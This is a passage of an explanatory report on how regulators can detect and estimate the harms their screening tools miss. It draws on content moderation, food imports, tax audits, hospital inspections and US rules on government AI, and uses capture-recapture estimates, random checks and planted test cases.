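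The regulators reply that hate also silences people. Tobias Schmid, director of the Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, argues that regulators can't defend free speech without firmly opposing hatred and incitement. Someone who leaves a platform after a stream of threats has lost some freedom, and each missed threat adds to that loss. The media authorities also stress that a person reviews every suspicion before they act on it. That review protects people from wrongful penalties, but it doesn't stop officials from reading their lawful posts.

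The strength of the objection depends largely on what happens to those posts afterwards. Wagner, also an AfD politician, points out that KIVI can process data on political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. He also cites a *Die Welt* newspaper report that several German states confirmed exchanges of information between their media authorities and domestic intelligence agencies. Other states denied this or declined to give details. The media authorities deny blanket surveillance and say that KIVI is used only to identify potentially illegal content. A lower threshold would be easier to defend if they quickly deleted their copies of lawful posts and shared nothing about them. But they also use rejected suspicions to train KIVI, so they may have to keep some lawful posts to reduce false alarms.

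The free-expression argument is weaker for the alcohol ads that the ASA screens. The advertisers are mostly companies, and an expert can usually check a false alarm in a few minutes. The ASA could therefore set a lower threshold than KIVI's, at least for clear rules such as the requirement to state alcohol content. But one of its stated aims for the next version of its model is to reduce false positives, which could increase misses unless the model itself improves.

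## How do misses come to light?

The ASA learned about its model's misses because experts read some of the ads the model had not flagged. A regulator that never checks unflagged cases has to wait for someone else, such as a sick customer or a suspicious accountant, to notice the harm.

Even then, the regulator may know only that a harm occurred. Someone has to look up the case in the tool's records to confirm that the tool missed it. A family's blood tests exposed the lead in the applesauce within months, but outsiders still don't know how the FDA's software rated the shipments.

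### What each route can reveal

The delays in this table are rough, and vary a lot from case to case.

| Route | What it can reveal | Usual delay | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured people and their doctors | Illness, even from a hazard the tool ignores | Days to months for sudden illness, years for slow harm | Someone suspecting the product |
| Complaints | Problems customers can see, such as pests | Days | An easy way to complain, and staff who read the complaints |
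| Insiders | Hidden fraud, or warnings that managers ignored | Months to years | Protection or a reward |
| Official auditors | Internal records, including scores and unpublished tests | Years | Legal access and a reason to look |
| Outside researchers | Patterns of error across thousands of cases | Years | Published data or code |
| Journalists | How several controls failed in one case | Months | Sources, and a story that readers care about |
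| Courts | Documents that a company or agency would rather keep private | Years | Someone with the money and evidence to sue |
| Other regulators | Harm that appears in data the first agency lacks | Days to months | Agencies sharing what they find |

Public complaints can reveal harm quickly. On 21 August 2015, a public website for reporting food poisoning received three reports about a Chipotle restaurant in California, and two days later it received 37 in a single day. According to *A Platform for Crowdsourced Foodborne Illness Surveillance*, this was before the local health department issued a press release. But the department may have known about the outbreak before announcing it, and a few successful examples don't show how many clusters of reports on the site are false alarms.

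Doctors and laboratories are slower, but they can connect patients who have never met. *Recent Use of Novel Data Streams During Foodborne Illness Cluster Investigations* explains that most US federal investigations of outbreaks from known germs start when laboratories find closely related germs in several patients, or when several people who ate the same thing seek medical care. Local health departments usually hear first and pass the information up, so the agency that regulates the food may be among the last to find out. The US meat regulator coordinated seven outbreak investigations in fiscal 2025 and learned of five of the outbreaks from the CDC, according to Food Safety Magazine.

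Sometimes a manufacturer finds the hazard before anyone is known to be ill. In late November 2025, routine checks at a Nestlé factory in the Netherlands found traces of cereulide, a bacterial toxin, in infant formula. The company told the authorities on 10 December. In January, investigators traced the toxin to a Chinese supplier's oil, which several manufacturers used, and the incident eventually affected more than 60 countries, according to the European Commission's *2025 Annual Report Alert & Cooperation Network* (2026). The Commission thinks the babies' exposure may have been too low to cause acute symptoms. If so, doctors would probably never have found the problem, and its discovery depended on the company testing its own product and reporting the result.

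Insiders can see problems that don't appear in a regulator's data, but they can't make anyone act. Szarfman emailed FDA colleagues in March 2021 to warn them about masking, and the emails became public five years later. The SEC received detailed complaints about Madoff and still didn't check his trades.

Auditors and outside researchers are the most likely to find a fault in the tool itself, because they can study many cases together. The first outside analysis of Chicago's restaurant model appeared four years after the city started using it, and was possible only because the city had published its data and code. Auditors can also find failures in how agencies respond that would be hard to see from any single outbreak. The European Ombudsman cites a 2010 report in which the EU's Court of Auditors concluded that the food alert system "does not ensure that the relevant alerts are launched".

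### Who exposed US corporate frauds?

The best count of who finds misconduct comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010). In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, they examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who started the chain of events that exposed it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

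In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Dyck and colleagues credit employees with 17% of these, the media with 13% and the SEC with 7%. Industry regulators exposed another 13%. Corporate fraud wasn't their main job, but they sometimes came across it while using their powers for something else. When the economists gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24% and the SEC's fell to 6%.

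Lawyers who sue on behalf of shareholders exposed only 3% of the cases. This may be partly because US law lets them demand a company's internal documents only once they have some evidence, so they usually sue after someone else has made the discovery.

Money seems to encourage insiders to come forward. People who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, and such fraud is common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare cases but only 14% of cases in other industries. Coming forward was also risky, since 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

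The sample leaves out frauds that nobody caught and those that companies stopped before the public heard of them. It also excludes companies with less than $750 million in assets, lawsuits that judges dismissed and settlements below $3 million. Dyck and colleagues later estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud normally comes to light, which suggests that many frauds went uncaught. Employees and journalists may be much less important for the other two-thirds, since they exposed none of it.

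The 7% therefore doesn't measure the SEC's sensitivity. It could understate what the SEC would have found, because journalists may have exposed some frauds first, but it also leaves out the frauds that nobody caught. The shares can also change quickly. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the SEC's share rose from 5% to 10% and auditors' from 6% to 24%. These figures all predate the AI models that FINRA and BaFin now use.

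More recent figures cover fraud against employers, such as theft and bribery. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by an association of fraud examiners, tips exposed 43% of cases and automated monitoring of transactions exposed 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees. But automated monitoring exposed fraud sooner, a median of 7 months after it began, compared with 12 for tips and 24 when the police told the organisation. This may be because software catches the kinds of fraud that are easier to spot early.

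### Which misses surface?

People are most likely to notice a harm that is sudden, unusual and traceable to one product, such as the rare clots after Janssen's vaccine. They would be much less likely to notice a food contaminant that slightly raises the risk of cancer 20 years later, because patients wouldn't remember what they had eaten and their doctors would have no reason to ask.

Harms spread thinly are also hard to see. Wethington and Bartlett (2004), in *The RUsick2 Foodborne Disease Forum for Syndromic Surveillance*, wrote that US authorities received reports of only about 1% to 2% of foodborne illnesses a year, and needed two or three reports to recognise an outbreak. Suppose each sick person has an independent 2% chance of appearing in a report, and officials need two reports. They would notice 91% of outbreaks that sicken 200 people but only 6% of those that sicken 20. If a screening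 tool missed one contaminated lot that sickened 200 people and ten that sickened 20 each, officials would probably discover the large one and few or none of the small ones, although the small lots together made just as many people ill.

Genetic testing now makes it easier to connect scattered patients, but doing so can still take years. Between 2023 and 2025, more than 400 people in Europe and North America fell ill with one strain of salmonella. Investigators traced the outbreak mainly to small tomatoes from Sicily and linked it to cases as far back as 2011, according to the European Commission.

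The misses a regulator knows about are a biased sample. Suppose a tool misses 100 sudden harms and 100 slow ones, and 30% of the sudden harms come to light but only 2% of the slow ones. The regulator would have 30 sudden harms and 2 slow ones on file. If it retrained the tool on those files, the tool would mostly get better at catching the harms that people already notice. The number of known misses would fall, and the regulator might conclude that it had nearly solved the problem.

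### Estimating the total from two routes

A regulator can use two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Biologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that a tool finds 120 harmful cases, complaints find 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The tool found 30 of the 50 cases that people complained about, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all harmful cases, the total must be 120 divided by 60%, or 200. In general,

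estimated total = (cases found by the tool × cases found by complaints) / cases found by both

which here is 120 × 50 / 30 = 200. The two routes found 140 different cases between them, so about 60 were found by neither. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 160 to 235.

*Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* used this method on two patient databases. One had 11,017 cases, the other had 4,548, and 3,869 were in both. The estimated total was 12,950, which implies that about 1,250 cases were in neither database. The estimate's accuracy depends on the databases being independent. If both were unlikely to include people who recovered at home without a test, the true total would be much higher.

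The same problem arises if a tool and the public both tend to notice obvious cases. The next table keeps the counts of 120, 50 and 30 but has 400 harmful cases instead of 200.

| Type of case | Harmful cases | Found by the tool | Found by complaints | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 80 | 35 | 28 |
| Hard to notice | 300 | 40 | 15 | 2 |
| All | 400 | 120 | 50 | 30 |

The regulator would see only the numbers of cases found in the bottom row, so it would again estimate a total of 200. But 260 cases would actually have escaped both routes, not 60.

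Estimates from real lists can differ widely for this reason. In *The use of capture-recapture methods to provide better estimates of the burden*, Hardstaff, Clough and colleagues (2018) compared three official lists of norovirus outbreaks from seafood in England. Together the lists contained 193 outbreaks. Applying the simple formula to each pair of lists gives estimated totals of about 200, 420 and 620.

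The lowest estimate comes from the pair of organisations that both got most of their reports from local government, so they tended to hear about the same outbreaks. The third organisation got most of its reports from hospitals and other health services and shared few outbreaks with the others, which made the estimates from the two pairs that included it too high. After allowing for these links between the lists, Hardstaff and colleagues estimated 360 outbreaks in total with one method and 480 with another, so the official lists had missed many outbreaks by either estimate.

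A more basic problem with import screening is that if the FDA flags a contaminated shipment and stops it at the port, nobody eats the food, so nobody complains about it. The two lists would barely overlap, and the formula would greatly overestimate the total. The method suits restaurants and online ads better, because customers can often see the problem before the regulator acts on a flag.

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, point out that it's often hard to find two independent sources. They solve this by making one source a random sample, drawn without regard to the other. Complaints can't replace such a sample, but they cost less and can still reveal a serious problem. If people complain about 50 harmful restaurants and the tool flagged only five of them, the regulator can tell that something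 is wrong without a precise estimate.

### What happens if the regulator stops listening?

A regulator that trusts its tool may move staff away from complaints. Suppose complaints then reveal 10 harmful cases instead of 50, and the tool has still flagged 60% of them. Known misses would drop from 20 to 4 even though the tool had not changed. The uncertainty range for its estimated sensitivity would also widen, from about 46–72% to about 31–83%.

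There is some evidence that people report more when reporting is easier. Wethington and Bartlett found that an online forum for people with sudden vomiting or diarrhoea more than quadrupled the reporting rate in its pilot area. In the ACFE survey, organisations with a hotline or similar system discovered fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 for those without one. Organisations with hotlines may be better run in other ways, so the hotline probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

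In drug safety, losing reports would weaken both the tool and the check on it. About 85% of the 60 confirmed safety signals that EU experts assessed in 2025 relied partly on reports of side effects, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Reports from patients and consumers in Europe fell by 11% that year, although the total from all sources rose slightly. The agency's new software for detecting signals went live only in December, so it can't explain most of the fall.

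Complaints to Germany's youth protection commission rose sharply while the authorities were making more use of the KIVI tool, which suggests that a tool needn't displace complaints. Chicago also kept inspecting restaurants in response to complaints once it had a model to schedule its routine visits.

Some additional ways of finding misses are not worth keeping. From 2018 to 2025, the EU ran a pilot in which drug companies searched its side-effect database for signals about certain medicines. According to the European Medicines Agency, the companies sent in 61 signals as separate notifications, and the authorities confirmed only one. One likely reason is that regulators were already searching the same database. Patients and doctors are harder to replace because they know things that aren't in the database yet.

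A regulator could instead feed complaints into its tool, as Santa Clara's experimental system does with restaurant reviews. This should help the tool catch more problems, but the complaints would no longer be an independent check. If the tool flags a restaurant because a customer's report of rats raised its score, the regulator can't tell whether the tool would have flagged it without the report. To find out, the regulator can save each restaurant's score from before the complaint arrived and use that score to decide whether the tool missed the problem.

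## How can a regulator measure what its tool misses?

A regulator can look for its tool's misses without waiting for patients or whistleblowers to reveal them. It can test the tool on past incidents, run it on new cases without acting on the results, check unflagged cases at random, plant known harmful cases, or examine every case for a limited period. The first two methods need few extra resources because they mostly use information the regulator already has. But only random checks and full examination can show what share of all harmful cases the tool misses.

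### Replaying past incidents

Staff take a past incident, such as a contaminated shipment that made people ill, and give the tool only the data available when the shipment arrived. If the shipment's score falls below the threshold, the tool would have missed it.

Later information can easily slip in. A firm's compliance history may now include the incident itself, and reports that arrived late may carry an earlier date. Late reports may have affected the reconstructed myocarditis alerts in this way.

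If the tool learns from past results, its training data must also stop at the date of the incident. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, built a replay like this for customs fraud. It goes through several years of import declarations a week at a time. Each week the model picks items to inspect, then retrains on the results for those items alone. This is more realistic than their earlier tests, which trained on 80% of old records and tested on the other 20%, because the model's early choices limit what it can learn later.

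A replay of past incidents can include only harms that someone noticed, which are a biased sample and usually few. A tool that caught ten past incidents out of ten could have a true sensitivity as low as 69%, and the developers may have adjusted it until it caught those ten. Replays are therefore better for finding out why a tool misses harms than how often it does.

### Running the tool silently

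The regulator can then run the tool on live cases without showing officers the scores, as the FDA did with its four import models. This can expose problems that don't appear in tests on old data. Kim and colleagues' customs model, DATE, did well on past records, but when they piloted it in a live environment, they found that drift "could be fatal" to its performance.

A pilot can also produce an impressive figure that has little to do with misses. DATE was introduced at two Nigerian ports in 2020, and The Asia Business Daily's *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced* reported that it detected fraud about 40 times more efficiently than inspecting everything. If this refers to the hit rate, a model that flagged one obvious fraud and missed the rest would have an even higher rate.

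Silent running doesn't solve the problem of selective labels, because officers still examine only the cases they would have examined anyway. But it makes two tools easier to compare. If both flag a shipment or both pass it, the shipment doesn't affect which tool catches more, so officers need to examine only a sample of the shipments on which the tools disagree. To estimate how much both tools miss, officers must also examine some shipments that neither flags, as the FDA planned to do in its seafood trial.

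### Checking unflagged cases at random

If a share *p* of unflagged shipments is harmful, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean checks, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 1%, or 90 misses among 9,000 unflagged shipments.

The next table shows how little a regulator can conclude from a clean result if the tool has caught 120 harmful shipments. The calculations account for large checks covering much of the 9,000 shipments.

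| Random checks, all clean | Misses still possible | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 264 | 31% |
| 300 | 88 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 83% |
| 3,000 | 7 | 94% |

If the tool has missed 80 shipments, a check of 300 will find two or three of them on average, and will find none about 7% of the time. To estimate the tool's sensitivity to within about ten percentage points (52% to 72%), the regulator would need about 2,000 checks, twice the number of shipments the tool flagged.

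Officers can reduce this number by checking a larger share of shipments just below the threshold, where misses are usually more common. In the earlier table of thresholds, 2,000 of the 9,000 unflagged shipments scored between the low and middle thresholds, and 50 of them were harmful. The other 7,000 scored lower and included 30 harmful ones.

Suppose officers open 250 of the first group and 350 of the second, and find six harmful shipments in the first and two in the second. Each shipment they opened in the first group stands for 8 (2,000 divided by 250), and each in the second stands for 20. The estimated number of misses is

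6 × 8 + 2 × 20 = 88

which gives a sensitivity of 58%. Without the weights, they would multiply all eight finds by 15 and estimate 120 misses, which is too many because they searched hardest where misses were most common.

With the best split of checks between the two groups, officers need about 17% fewer checks than with simple random sampling for the same precision. Officers would need 44% fewer if 70 of the 80 misses were close to the threshold. The reduction is therefore modest unless the tool already ranks shipments well.

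Checks must include shipments with very low scores, even though checking only near the threshold would save more. Shipments with hazards that the tool's builders didn't anticipate can get very low scores, and weights can't correct for a group that nobody checks. Officers must also examine unflagged shipments as thoroughly as flagged ones. If they send flagged food to a laboratory but only look at the rest, they will find few of the misses that only a test can detect.

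### What the US learns from random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has one of the largest programmes of random checks. It picks about 15,000 tax returns a year for research audits, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). The IRS divides taxpayers into groups by income and the tax credits they claim. It then draws returns at random from each group and weights the results to represent the whole country.

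Auditors go through these returns almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit covers only specific issues. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. A recent estimate was $441 billion. These audits can also reveal new ways of avoiding tax.

The IRS also uses the random audits to train the risk score that helps it choose ordinary audits. It excludes the results of ordinary audits from the training data, which avoids the feedback loop that arises when a model is trained on cases it helped select.

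The programme has two main weaknesses. Even a thorough auditor can't find all hidden income, especially among the very rich, so the IRS has to adjust its estimates statistically. The number of random audits has also been falling, and the IRS is under pressure to cut it further. The tax gap is also different from the software's miss rate. To calculate the miss rate, the IRS could look up how each randomly chosen return scored and work out what share of the unpaid tax was on returns the software would have passed over.

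### Planting test cases

Airports project fake weapons into X-ray images, and undercover testers also try to carry banned items through the checkpoint. The undercover attempts test the whole process, including the search after an alarm.

A food regulator could do much the same. It could test the software alone by adding an invented import filing to the data, or test the software, the officers and the laboratory together by sending a real, clearly traceable shipment. The second test is more realistic but slower and more expensive, and staff must make sure nobody eats the food.

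Planting cases is efficient when harm is rare. If the tool has missed harm in 0.9% of unflagged shipments, officers would have to open about 5,600 of them to find 50 misses. If the regulator instead plants 50 harmful cases and the tool flags 45, the tool's sensitivity to cases like those is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%.

However, that figure depends on the mix of planted cases. Say the regulator plants 40 easy cases, of which the tool flags 36, and 10 hard ones, of which it flags 3. The combined sensitivity is 78%. But if half of real harms are hard to detect, the tool's sensitivity in practice is 60%. Staff will tend to plant too many easy cases because they base them on harms they already recognise, and they can't plant a hazard nobody has thought of. The mammogram experiment described earlier was stronger than most such tests because it used real cancers.

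Import software poses a further difficulty because it relies on a firm's history. An invented firm has none, so staff may learn little from its score about how the tool treats established importers. Using a real firm's name would solve this, but a fake violation could then damage that firm's record. Staff need to keep the test cases out of compliance histories and training data.

### Examining everything

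A regulator can avoid sampling error by examining every case for a period. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) used records from four African countries whose customs services inspected nearly 100% of imports. Between 1.6% and 8.2% of the items were illicit. With records like these, a customs service can calculate how many frauds a new tool would have missed at any threshold. It should do this before it cuts inspections, which all four services planned to do.

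Complete records aren't necessarily accurate, though. The busiest of the four countries imported 4.17 million items over five years, or about 2,300 a day. Mai and colleagues treat the inspection results as correct, but officers working at that pace probably missed some frauds.

A hospital regulator in England carried out a slower version of this test. The Care Quality Commission had a screening tool called Intelligent Monitoring, which scored each National Health Service trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) on about 150 indicators, such as death rates, waiting times and staff surveys. Each indicator counted as 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk, and

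risk score = sum of the indicator scores / (2 × number of indicators)

The commission had promised to inspect every trust by July 2016, whatever its score, so Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, could compare the scores with the ratings from 103 later inspections. They counted a trust as performing poorly if inspectors rated it "Inadequate" or "Requires improvement".

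| Risk score | Inspections | Performing poorly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (bands 1 to 3) | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| Low (bands 4 to 6) | 53 | 43 | 81% |

The tool missed 43 of the 82 poor performers, so its sensitivity was 48%. Since it rated 49% of the trusts as high risk, it did no better than picking trusts at random. If the commission had inspected only the high-risk trusts, it would have found that 78% of them were poor performers and might have concluded that the tool worked very well.

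The tool did slightly better at identifying the worst trusts. The top risk band contained 26% of all the trusts but 46% (6 of 13) of those that inspectors rated "Inadequate". With so few cases, this could be due to chance.

Griffiths and colleagues suggest several explanations. The tool gave every indicator equal weight, and its data covered whole trusts, which could hide a bad ward in a good hospital. The inspectors' ratings might also have been unreliable, or might have measured something different from the indicators. Full examination can't settle this, because it depends on the same ratings.

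The commission also chose the order of inspections partly on other grounds. If it inspected trusts with low scores but worrying reputations early, the tool would look worse than it was. That concern would disappear once the commission had inspected every trust, but the study covered only 55% of them.

Hospital quality may still be predictable even if one score fails to predict it. *Wisdom of patients* (2017) found that a score based on patients' feedback identified a high-risk group of organisations for inspection.

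### Should auditors read the flags or the rest?

A regulator with only a few hundred checks has to decide where to use them. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) proposes a way to decide. It is meant for economists who use AI to label large numbers of documents, but regulators have a similar problem.

Farahat's example is a language model that read 35,618 job ads on LinkedIn and labelled the ones for remote jobs. About 95% of the ads it flagged were for remote jobs, according to their text, so the model would have passed the usual check, which covers only flagged ads. But it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. It tended to miss long ads that mentioned remote work only once, and these were often for better-paid jobs. An economist relying on the labels would have underestimated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%.

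The method starts with a pilot of 150 to 300 records, some flagged and some not. Two readers judge each record separately without seeing the AI's label. The researcher uses their answers to estimate the ratio of misses to false alarms and to check whether the missed cases differ from the ones the AI caught. The researcher then directs the next batch of checks to where errors do more damage. If the pilot finds no errors in a group, the researcher uses the rule of three to set an upper limit on the error rate instead of assuming it is zero.

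In the job ads, the first 350 records were enough to show that the next batch should come from unflagged records, because there were about 22 misses for every false alarm. In simulated data with more false alarms than misses, a pilot of 400 records was inconclusive, but one of 1,500 correctly showed that the next batch should come from flagged records.

Farahat measures damage by the error in a pay estimate, so a regulator would have to adapt the method to its own aim. If the regulator already examines every flagged case, all the extra checks should go to unflagged ones. If it can't examine every flagged case, as with the FDA's import models, it has to divide the checks between flagged and unflagged cases. For the 10,000 shipments, using about 80% of the checks on unflagged shipments would give the most precise estimate of sensitivity.

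The 55% figure also overstates how badly the model read the ads. Only about 27% of the ads it missed said in the text that the job was remote, and about half said nothing either way. A better model could have caught the first group from the same text, but not the second. When a regulator examines its own tool's misses, it should likewise separate the harms that were evident in the text from those that were not.

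Farahat also found suggestive evidence that extra information can sway a reader's judgment. When a reader could see the salary, their decisions about which jobs were remote followed pay about three times as closely as when they couldn't. Officers doing random checks shouldn't see the tool's score either, because they might defer to it (automation bias).

### Reserving inspections for learning

A regulator can build random checks into the tool itself. In the simplest version, the tool picks 90% of inspections by risk score and 10% at random, then retrains on all the results.

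*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) shows why this might be necessary. In its simulations of insurance claims, a model could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud if the claims investigated were always those it scored as most suspicious, however many were investigated. Choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted risk, seemed to fix this. A claim with a 20% predicted chance of fraud would then be ten times as likely to be investigated as one with a 2% chance.

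If the food regulator's risk estimates were right, officers would find fewer harmful shipments under this lottery, about 93 instead of 120, because about 400 of the 1,000 inspections would go to shipments below the threshold.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues used the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate several ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. Each year, the simulated tax authority could audit 600 of more than 10,000 returns. The goals were to recover as much unpaid tax as possible and to estimate the average amount that people underpaid.

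| How the software chose audits | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Same, but with 10% at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Lottery weighted by risk | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and spread is how much they varied from one run to the next. (Audits that changed the tax by less than $200 count as finding nothing.)

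In the weighted lottery, the result for a return with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times. This removes the bias in theory and nearly removed it in the simulation. Henderson and colleagues prefer this method because law or policy often requires US agencies to use unbiased estimates.

However, any single estimate from the lottery could be far off. Its typical error, counting both bias and spread, is about 31%, compared with 10% for the version that chooses 10% of audits at random. A regulator that mainly wants to know whether its tool is getting worse might prefer a slightly biased but steadier estimate.

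The version without random audits recovered the most tax in this simulation, but the difference was within the margin of error. The model also started with good data, because the tax authority's first two years of audits were entirely random. In customs simulations, however, Kim and colleagues found that inspecting a mix of likely frauds and items the model was unsure about eventually outperformed inspecting likely frauds alone. Their method deliberately picks varied, uncertain items, so this isn't evidence for random checks in particular.

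The best share to reserve for exploration also varies. It was different in each of the four countries Mai and colleagues studied. Their software sets the share anywhere from 0% to 100% of inspections, based on the model's recent hit rate and how much new imports differ from those of the past four weeks. This is a sensible way to look for new frauds, but to measure misses a regulator should also set a minimum, because a long quiet period could otherwise reduce the random checks to almost nothing.

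### Do random checks waste inspections?

Many regulators would object that they have too few inspectors to send any to places that look safe. Ribas and Bermudez (2022), in *Risk-based regulation for all*, even say there is a consensus against both random inspections and trying to inspect everything.

In the tax simulation, choosing every audit at random recovered less than a third as much money as targeting did. Reserving only 10% of audits for random selection cost about 5% of the revenue. About 11 more of the 600 audits each year found nothing, but the bias in the estimated underpayment fell by more than half. If the same percentages applied to the whole $441 billion tax gap, the error from bias would fall from about $72 billion to $27 billion.

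The drawbacks would be similar in the example of the 10,000 shipments. Suppose the regulator moves 100 of its 1,000 inspections from the lowest-scoring flagged shipments to randomly chosen unflagged ones. It would find about nine fewer harmful shipments among the flagged ones and about one more among the unflagged ones. So roughly eight more harmful shipments would get through each year, and sensitivity would fall from 60% to 56%.

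The regulator could avoid this by paying for 100 extra inspections. At an assumed $1,000 each, including the cost of the importer's delay, they would add $100,000 to the $1 million it already spends.

Random checks are worthwhile if they help officers catch at least as many harmful shipments as the eight a year they cause officers to miss. In the earlier example, a contaminated ingredient added 50 harmful shipments from new firms after the tool had stopped flagging them. If those firms sent 1,000 shipments, 50 random checks among them would have a 92% chance of finding at least one with the ingredient. Officers could then test other shipments that contained it, and would need to catch only 8 of the 50 to make up for the eight missed.

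In a year without such a surprise, the checks would cost more than their catches were worth. If spread evenly over all the unflagged shipments, 100 checks would also be too few to give a useful estimate of what the tool misses. A small regulator should therefore aim some of its random checks at groups the tool rarely flags, and combine several years of results.

The extra burden on honest firms can be small. Officers already inspect 880 harmless shipments because of the tool's false alarms, and moving 100 inspections to random selection would raise this to about 888. Tax audits are more intrusive, especially line-by-line ones. Henderson and colleagues note that people can see an audit that finds nothing as unfair and may comply less afterwards. This is a good reason to keep the random share small and to tell people they were chosen at random.

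Random checks waste inspections only if targeted ones would find more problems. Because 80% of the inspected hospital trusts performed poorly and the score couldn't identify them, Griffiths and colleagues suggested that the commission might do better to keep inspecting every trust in turn or to choose trusts at random.

### What to publish, and when to test again

The most useful figure to report is the tool's sensitivity, with its confidence interval. The regulator should also say how many unflagged cases it checked and how it chose them. Readers learn far more from "We checked 2,000 unflagged shipments at random, found 18 harmful ones and estimate that the tool catches 60% of harmful shipments (52% to 72%)" than from "The tool is 90% accurate." If some checks were inconclusive, the regulator can calculate the sensitivity twice, counting those cases first as harmful and then as harmless.

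The regulator should also break the results down by type of harm, since a tool can do well overall but poorly on the most dangerous harms. It should do the same for groups such as neighbourhoods, languages, and small or new firms. Each breakdown needs enough checks of its own, so a regulator that can't do them all should start with the most serious harms and say which groups it hasn't tested.

A published figure goes out of date when the world or the tool changes. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reviews 15 methods for detecting drift, which may be sudden, gradual or recurring. These methods typically look for significant changes in a model's behaviour or performance over time. With a screening tool, staff can mostly track only the hit rate, which can rise even as misses increase. A measure like the one Mai and colleagues use, which compares new imports with recent ones, can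 warn staff that trade has changed without any inspection results, but it doesn't show whether the tool now misses more.

Some changes are easier to anticipate. Henderson and colleagues point out in *Beyond Ads* that an amendment to a food safety law can change what firms must report. A model trained on the old forms may then lack some of the data it needs. Staff can schedule a new test as soon as they hear of such a change. They should also schedule one when they alter the threshold, add a data source or install a new version of the model.

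A regulator can retest an updated tool on shipments its officers have already examined. The officers know which of those shipments were harmful, so they can run the new version on them, with the same sampling weights, and see which ones it would have flagged. If the regulator updated its tool every three months and needed 2,000 new checks each time, it might never finish testing one version before the next arrived. Reusing old checks works as long as trade hasn't changed much and nobody has used those shipments to train the new version.

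## What do the rules require, and who checks the regulator?

The main US, British and EU rules on government AI do not specifically require a regulator to estimate how much harm its screening tool misses. The US and EU rules require testing that could include such an estimate, but only for tools in a high-risk category. Agencies usually make the first decision about which of their own tools belong in that category. The FDA had no high-risk tools in the 2025 federal inventory.

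### What the US memo asks for

The US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, covers nearly all executive agencies, including independent regulators such as the SEC. It does not cover FINRA, a private body. The memo still appears to be in force. OMB listed no replacement among its memos up to June 2026, and its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds to M-25-21 without replacing it.

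Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights, health or safety, among other things. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and invite feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had done all this or stop using the system.

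An agency could comply without measuring misses, because the memo doesn't specify which errors to count. In the invented example of 10,000 shipments, the agency could report 90.4% accuracy and a 12% hit rate, and leave out the 80 harmful shipments that got through. The required monitoring includes periodic human review "where feasible", but staff could review only flagged cases. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, but that person works for the same agency.

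The right to appeal also does little about misses. If officers detain an importer's shrimp, the importer knows about the decision and can object to it. Someone who falls ill from shrimp that the tool passed has no decision to appeal, and may never learn that a tool was involved.

OMB considered this kind of failure. Its memo says that AI can create risks even when nobody notices a decision, such as when it "silently declines to take an action". That describes a miss, but it appears in a section on how risks arise, and none of the required practices includes counting misses.

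Some tools fall outside these requirements entirely. The memo's definition of AI excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so it probably excludes PREDICT, even though such rules can miss as much as a trained model. An agency can also exempt a pilot of limited scale and duration if its chief AI officer certifies the pilot. This exemption might cover the FDA's one-day inspections. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks or seriously obstruct critical work, but the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

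### Does a tool that only sorts reports affect safety?

Drug makers must send the FDA a field alert report when they learn of certain quality problems in drugs they have already distributed. These reports can help the FDA decide which factories to inspect. Citeline's *US FDA's Surveillance Office Using Predictive Analytics To Measure Pharmaceutical Quality* describes a pilot in which the agency analysed 346 of these reports and found that they could help inspectors identify factories that tend to investigate their own faults poorly.

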